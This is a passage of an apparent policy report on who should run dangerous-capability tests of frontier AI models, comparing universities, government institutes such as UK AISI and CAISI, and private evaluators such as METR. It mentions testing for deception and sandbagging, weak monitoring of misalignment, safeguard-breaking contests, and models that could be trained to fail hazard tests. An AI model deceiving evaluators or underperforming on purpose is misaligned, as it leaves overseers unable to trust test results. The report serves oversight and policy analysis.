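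Laws could reduce the dependence on goodwill. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But these audits check whether a company meets its obligations, not what its models can do. The developer also still hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

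### Is government money safer?

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* describes a possible network of testing institutes at universities and non-profit organisations, with stable funding free of commercial pressure. Governments would presumably have to provide most of that money, and their funding is not always stable. The main American programme that gives academics computing power, the National AI Research Resource, still has no permanent legal basis. Trišović and Sivaloganathan report that public funding appeared on 45% of computer science papers after 2022, down from 53% before.

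Industry is also outspending governments. In 2021, the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Politicians can cut a researcher's funding because they dislike the findings, sometimes with a company's encouragement. Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds worked with members of Congress to add language to a federal spending bill that would bar funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the tobacco industry. A professor funded entirely by public grants could still lose them for offending a company.

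People inside government are vulnerable to pressure too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had been pushed out as head of CAISI after four days. A tenured professor is much harder to remove, but technical staff paid from a professor's federal grant may have to leave when the grant ends.

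A university would be safest with several funders whose interests differ, none of them providing so much money that the laboratory would close without it. It should also hold enough in reserve to finish any test it has started and publish the report. For a single study as expensive as Active Site's laboratory trial, that reserve would be nearly $2 million.

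## How do government laboratories and institutes compare?

Governments, unlike universities, can grant security clearances and pass laws that make companies cooperate. Clearances matter most in tests about nuclear weapons, because US law treats many of the correct answers as secret.

### Tests that need a security clearance

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, and how to produce the uranium and plutonium that go into them. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but this information, known as Restricted Data, is secret from the start unless the government has released it. Lawyers call it "born secret". In the government's view, this applies even to a weapon design that someone works out at home from library books.

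It is unclear whether this view would hold up in court. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The same question could now arise over text that an AI model writes from public documents.

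The law restricts who can mark a model's answers and where. If a model gives the dimensions of a weapon component, only someone who knows the real dimensions can tell whether it is right, and confirming the answer to a colleague without clearance would give away the secret. The marker therefore needs a clearance, and the marking scheme has to stay at an approved site. The model also has to run on approved computers, because a correct answer may itself be secret. A university could ask a model about reactor physics on an ordinary campus, but the answers would be weak evidence of whether the model could help build a bomb.

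The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear warheads, has worked with Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

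After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. They used it to develop a classifier, a program that flags the worrying conversations. They tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts and NNSA checked the results, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports 96% accuracy in testing. Real users are less predictable than invented prompts, though Anthropic says early data from real conversations looked good.

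The published results describe the classifier but not how much Claude knew about weapons, so outsiders have to trust that the agency's experts looked hard enough. But the secret work produced something other companies can use, because Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This suggests that a government host can make dangerous findings useful without publishing them.

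### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, has worked with OpenAI on biology. In 2024, it announced a plan to test whether GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe laboratory procedure. Earlier studies had mostly used written tasks, but GPT-4o could also process images and audio. OpenAI said the work would cover a voice system it had not yet released.

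The pilot study that followed, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), instead tested Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to insert DNA into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to make a small protein, which the researchers looked for with a mass spectrometer. Some participants could use an AI reasoning model, while a control group had only the internet.

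In its summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory says the findings show ways AI can raise beginners' skills, for good purposes and possibly for bad ones. A pilot is weak evidence for that because it mainly tests whether the method works. Active Site's much larger trial found no overall advantage for people with AI, although it used a harder set of tasks. People who choose to work at a national laboratory, even in other jobs, may also be better at following technical instructions than most beginners.

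This experiment did not need a weapons laboratory. Students put DNA into *E. coli* in teaching laboratories all over the world, and a university could have recruited the beginners more easily. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos contributed experienced scientists and a new group that assesses AI risks, and a good biology department could have offered much the same. National laboratories are only one option for harmless substitute tasks in biology, though they are essential for work involving nuclear secrets.

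### Two institutes without legal powers

Most government testing of frontier models happens at institutes rather than weapons laboratories. UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency better known for measurements and technical standards. By October 2026, CAISI had officially become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

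| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press |
| Power to demand a model | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | None; it signs agreements with companies |
| Access | Includes unreleased models with cyber safeguards off | Includes unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed, and testing in classified environments |
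| Work completed | More than 30 frontier systems studied by the end of 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publication | Publishes results, including a report on its own accident | Had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 |

British ministers set up the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the US commerce secretary announced its American counterpart the same year. No law created either institute, so a later minister or commerce secretary can change its purpose without asking the legislature.

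CAISI has impressive access for such a small body. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated earlier ones with other companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says specialists from across the government can join CAISI's tests. They meet in a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so CAISI can draw on expertise it lacks. A university can also assemble experts from many fields, but few of them would be allowed to read an intelligence report about what a hostile state is trying to build.

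Companies probably cooperate with governments because a government can keep their secrets and because they have reason to stay on good terms with a large customer and possible regulator. A professor who asks for access to the same model has much less to offer.

### What Zero Energy took to build

A well-connected government host can draw on outside expertise and test models before release, as UK AISI did with its Zero Energy range. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, a private security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The testers had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released the model.

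| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier ranges, whose target AISI describes as a small, weakly defended company network.

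A university could easily afford the 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost roughly $2,000 at those prices, and it could also hire SpecterOps. It would have more trouble getting the national cyber defence agency to review its design, or persuading OpenAI to hand over a model, with the safeguards off, a week before launch.

The biggest obstacle would be building another range when models solve the current one. Both new models solved the range the first time AISI tried them on it, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Measuring the next model will require a harder one. A permanent institute can start building it at once, whereas a university team might have to apply for another grant.

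Early access did not get AISI's findings to the public before the release, however. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability "Critical", OpenAI's own term, when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI's report supporting that rating came out on 1 December. OpenAI may have seen the results sooner, but AISI had no power to delay the release, whatever it found.

### The voluntary framework and the bills in Congress

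The United States has tried to make government testing of AI models' hacking ability more regular. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a presidential order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing the most advanced American models before release, and the White House finished it by early August. Companies can decline to take part. An unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and said talks about next steps were under way.

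The administration has apparently chosen to keep the framework from the public. There are good reasons to withhold some of it. A company that knew the test tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a description of a hard hacking test might help a hacker. But a framework should also specify who sees the results and what happens to a model that turns out to be dangerous. Publishing those rules would let outsiders see whether the government had followed them, and it would not help anyone break into a computer.

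As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
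| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect others |

They are unlikely to pass this year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so supporters would have to introduce it again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. Under the draft, the government would employ the testers but the company would provide the site, so dangerous models would stay where they already are. The testers might find it harder to remain independent of company staff they saw every day.

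Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. So a government can compel access to a model without employing the testers or owning the laboratory. University researchers could do the work under its authority if they had a secure enough place to do it.

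### Evidence from nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of inspection in other industries, mostly American, ranging from aircraft safety to company accounts. Government bodies tended to do more of the work of devising checks, collecting evidence and judging it themselves when the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were poorly understood, the evidence was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to verify. They also did more when a few companies dominated the industry, since there was less to inspect.

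Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could run simpler black-box tests and check how a company is managed, under government supervision. Under this division, government would run the tests for nuclear weapons knowledge discussed earlier, and others would run the routine question set.

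The argument is sensible, but the numbers behind it are inconclusive. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven features and averaged the scores. Cybersecurity at nuclear power stations averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and the approval of radio devices both averaged 1.43. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86. At the top of that range, it would need closer government inspection than a nuclear power station's computers, but at the bottom it would rank below the cybersecurity of electricity grids, where private inspectors do much more of the work.

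The hacking results of late 2026 suggest that the high end is now more accurate, at least for cyber tests. When Stein and colleagues wrote, no model had broken into a well-defended network on its own or attacked real companies during a test.

A deeper problem is that the comparison describes what governments do without measuring how well it works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Aviation is one of the industries with the most government involvement. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public inspector does not help much if it relies on the company for the difficult parts. UK AISI and CAISI similarly depend on companies for access.

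Stein and colleagues estimated how many government staff AI would need by taking the number in other industries and scaling it to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They call these figures rough and settle on "hundreds". The AI industry has grown a great deal since then, so a tiny division of the Commerce Department is unlikely to be large enough.

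The argument doesn't rule out universities either. Stein and colleagues would accept auditors who are appointed by a public body and have the necessary clearances, and they note that these auditors could include academics. The main condition in their scheme is that the company doesn't choose or pay the tester, which a university researcher working for the government could meet.

### Anthrax and bird flu at the CDC

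The US government runs some of the country's most secure biology laboratories. They provide a way to check the common assumption that a government site is safer than a campus because it has guards, fences and vetted staff.

In June 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, then sent the samples to two CDC laboratories with weaker precautions. About a week later, a colleague found bacteria growing on a plate that should have been clear. Dozens of employees might have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but none fell ill. The CDC's own investigation found that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the work. The team could have used a harmless strain instead.

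Another accident at the CDC came to light the following month. Earlier in the year, a CDC flu laboratory had contaminated samples of a fairly mild bird flu virus with the much deadlier H5N1 and sent them to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory, where the chickens died. The poultry scientists worked out why and told the CDC's flu team in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July. According to door records, the scientist who prepared the samples had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least 90.

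These mistakes look much like those at universities. Wisconsin's biosafety committee heard about the loose air hose after eight weeks, and at the CDC the news took about six weeks to reach the agency's leaders. The CDC also helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, so it was failing to follow the kind of rules it enforced at universities. The conflict of interest that Richard Ebright sees in university biosafety committees also exists when a government inspects itself.

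### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made a similar mistake for about 12 years. Dugway grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories, which used them to develop tests and detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that some of the spores it had received from Dugway were alive. Investigators found that Dugway had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories and contractors around the world. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

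The radiation had not killed all the spores, and Dugway's checks had missed the live ones. When the Defense Department re-examined the stored batches, about half still contained live spores. Dugway had fences, guards and cleared staff, but these security measures could not verify that the spores were dead. Like OpenAI in July 2026, Dugway learned of the problem only after an outside organisation noticed something wrong.

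These cases undermine the idea that a secure building and a security clearance prevent accidents. UK AISI's accident in July 2026 is similar evidence for AI testing. The cases don't show that government laboratories are more dangerous than university ones, because nobody has reliable figures for accidents per experiment and government sites do some of the riskiest work.

Clearances are meant to stop deliberate misuse, but they are not perfect at that either. In 2001, someone posted anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for years at the Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before a trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

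Government agencies have also lost hacking tools. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection that security researchers traced to the National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used one of the tools in WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide and disrupted hospitals in England. A university holding unpublished software flaws would probably have been easier to steal from. But if even an intelligence agency can't keep such flaws secret, the safest policy for any host is to hold as few as possible and report them quickly to the software's developers.

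### The price of secrecy

Classifying a test helps keep dangerous results from spreading, but it also makes the test's flaws harder to find. Because Wang and colleagues published ExploitGym, readers could see that Mythos Preview had received extra instructions and fewer AI judges. Nobody outside the government can look for similar flaws in a classified test. Cleared scientists can check each other's work, but there are few of them and they often work for the same agencies. A mistake like the one in UK AISI's instructions, which made a task seem to have no legitimate solution, could go unnoticed for years in a test that few people were allowed to read.

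Secrecy at the two institutes is partly a choice. For Zero Energy, UK AISI published the number, length and cost of the runs but not the attacks. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI may have good reasons to keep some of that research private, but it is hard to believe that all of it is too dangerous to summarise.

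Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks intended for government agencies, through a partnership with the centre. This is better than nothing, but the public source for a government-backed test is then a company that sells services to AI developers, while the government itself says little.

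### Hiring people and keeping them

Only American citizens can hold most federal civil service jobs or get the clearance needed to see nuclear weapon designs. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so these rules exclude people whom a university could hire. Clearances can also take months, a long delay when an AI test may go out of date in less than a year.

Government institutes also have difficulty matching industry pay. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, which is modest by AI company standards. UK AISI has partly got round British civil service pay limits by giving technical staff an allowance on top of their salaries. In 2025 it advertised senior posts at up to about £145,000, more than half of which was the allowance. This is still much less than an AI company might offer, but it compares well with most university salaries.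 A university hosting dangerous-capability tests would therefore compete with government institutes as well as companies for the same small group of people.

Federal News Network's opinion piece *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the United States needs to rebuild its expertise at once. The turnover at the top of CAISI supports that view. Collin Burns was its head for four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and in November CAISI still had no permanent leader. Technical staff can keep working without one, but companies and other agencies may not know who at CAISI can make commitments to them.

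### Who controls the testers?

Politicians can also easily change which dangers an institute looks for, without dismissing anyone. In February 2025 the British government renamed UK AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change did no obvious harm to its work on hacking and biological weapons, and may have brought it more money and attention.

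The pressure on CAISI is more direct. In October 2026 the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials out of the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

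The move has some advantages. Test results are useful only if somebody acts on them, and that is more likely when testers can speak to the president's advisers than when they have to go through a large department. The National Cyber Director's office also knows a good deal about hacking. During an emergency like the one in July 2026, saving a few days could matter more than having an independent reporting line.

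But the White House also wants American AI companies to succeed. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. An official who works closely with the people leading that work may hesitate to say that an American model is too dangerous to release. No one has shown that this has changed a test result, but because CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had.

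A few simple rules would reduce the risk. Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish the main finding of every completed test within a set time, leaving out only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. It could also require officials who wanted to keep a whole result secret to explain why to a congressional committee with the necessary clearances. A university would still be freer to criticise the government, but staff at a government centre could then also publish findings that the White House disliked.

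## How do private evaluators compare?

Private organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models. They lack a government's legal powers and a university's long history, but they can hire people and sign contracts without waiting for approval from a minister or a faculty committee.

### Charities, companies and auditors

Some private evaluators mainly run tests on a model. Red-team firms attack it to find ways around its safeguards. Auditors check whether a company's claims about its models and precautions are true, and may not run any tests.

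| Organisation | Legal form | Main work in this field | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US non-profit | Tests of how well models work alone on long tasks; reviews of companies' risk reports | Donations |
| SecureBio | US non-profit | Biological risk, including work on the Virology Capabilities Test | Grants and donations |
| Apollo Research | Began under a charity's sponsorship; now apparently a public benefit corporation | Tests for deception and sandbagging | Grants at first, with more commercial work since |
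| Irregular | Company with venture capital | Hacking tests and cyber ranges | Investors and AI companies |
| Gray Swan | Company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers | Contests to break models' safeguards; security software | Investors and customers |
| EquiStamp | Company | Building and running tests under contract | Clients |

A public benefit corporation can make profits, but its directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The AI developer Anthropic is one too, so the legal form doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will resist pressure from a client.

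An evaluator's personal and business ties can matter more than its legal form. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A few months later, OpenAI used a Gray Swan contest to test its o3-mini model. Both facts were public, and the contest was probably fair, but an accounting firm could not audit a company if one of the firm's founders sat on the company's board.

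Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. It then names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping customers adopt the models it is evaluating.

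### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what a private evaluator can do with a company's internal information. METR assessed whether the company's argument about risk was sound, so it did not need pathogens or unpublished software flaws.

The October 2026 review covered one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the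 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion and cannot check it.

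The review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, because they know about it while they write, but there is little sign of that in this review, which is blunt.

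METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey was in any case too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

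### What deeper access added

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because a company that uses its models to help build their successors may have less time to notice a danger. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

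In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below double, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above double was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate but misleading, and only someone who had seen both versions could know that.

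In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

The public cannot see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was protected by its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

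| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model for 10 business days, for tests on five tasks | Could review and edit METR's summary; METR approved the final wording |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

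The ten days for Opus 5.5 were twice what Anthropic's outside evaluators had in 2025, but half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest level of access. METR (2026) notes that it worked under an unpaid agreement and did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's safety thresholds, so "independently tested by METR" does not mean that METR confirmed the company followed its rules.

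### Evidence or verdicts?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that talk of "verifying" AI companies is premature because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, researchers with nothing to gain from faster AI could join the debate, and outsiders could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

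METR came fairly close to this standard when it investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face accident. It published its report on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts and code. According to Cotra, a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as METR can.

Cotra wants rival companies to learn from the evidence, and the November assessment fell well short of that because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that rivals might learn from. Both positions make sense, since an explanation of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. A university that insisted on publishing everything would probably never have seen that evidence. METR accepted the redactions, so the public has its well-informed judgment but must take it largely on trust.

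A critic writing as SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not deserve that trust because it is too small and too close to the companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw.

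Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. SE Gyges is right to object to the comparison, because a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot dismiss its supervisors. But the charge that METR is no check at all goes too far. METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that its evidence was inadequate. A captive evaluator would be reluctant to publish either finding.

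### When the company under test pays

METR tests Anthropic's models without payment, but Irregular and EquiStamp are businesses that need customers. An evaluator that depends on fees has to consider whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract. It can spend less time on the most worrying result, or accept a narrower question than it would have chosen, without falsifying anything. An AI company can also approach several evaluators and hire the one with the most convenient methods.

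The best evidence on private evaluators comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report emissions as legal when they exceeded the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

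The economists changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the payment rule. The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy in AI testing, because two competent teams can get different scores from the same model, whereas a smokestack has one correct reading at a given moment. Still, the experiment is good evidence that honest reporting depends on who chooses and pays the inspector.

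An AI version could work similarly. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body would assign an evaluator from an approved list. With so few qualified evaluators, the assignment would not be very random, and companies would object to admitting a team they had not picked. Insurers could also pay. American fire insurers backed the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation, because they lost money when faulty equipment burned buildings down. But insurers currently have no trusted assessments of AI, as Freedman and Hadfield pointed out, so somebody else would have to pay for the first ones.

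METR relies on donations, which avoid the problem of fees. But it still needs access, and a donor can lose interest. An unpaid evaluator also has no contractual claim on a company that gives it 10 days when it asked for 20.

### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Sometimes outsiders do not know who paid for a test. In November 2024 the non-profit research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had commissioned it. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the same time.

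Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know of OpenAI's role or that it could see most of the problems and their solutions. After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, explained that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch withheld the solutions to a smaller set of problems so that it could check whether OpenAI had kept to the agreement.

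The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the result isn't evidence of cheating. But many people were ready to suspect cheating because the funding had been hidden and OpenAI had the solutions.

A company wants its model to do well on mathematics problems, which are harmless, but it may want a low score on a test of biological weapons skills. If it secretly owned the test questions, it could train the model to fail them, and the public might take the low score as good news. An evaluator should therefore refuse any contract that stops it from naming its funder, and should publish who can see the questions and answers. Universities should follow the same rules, because academics also often fail to disclose their ties to industry.

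### Four levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Even an honest evaluator can mislead people who don't know how deeply it investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what a tester can do with a model, AALs apply to the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally.

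| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
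| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less on trust and examine the company's systems and processes as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception by the company on anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review, which relied on Anthropic's account, looks like AAL-1 at most. Its November assessment seems closer to AAL-2, at least on research speed, because METR could examine internal data itself. In neither case could METR rule out that the company was hiding something.

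Brundage and colleagues also want audits to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and their appendix covers the risks of the present arrangement and the alternatives.

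To enforce all this, they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created that board in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. In the AI version, the government would have the final say on the standards, but the overseer could act as quickly as a private body.

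The proposal is sound, though many of its supporters have something to gain from it. Several of the paper's 45 or so contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that could sell or perform audits. The overseer would also be regulating a profession that hardly exists yet. And the accounting board did not address the central problem, which is that American companies still pay their own auditors.

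### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board.

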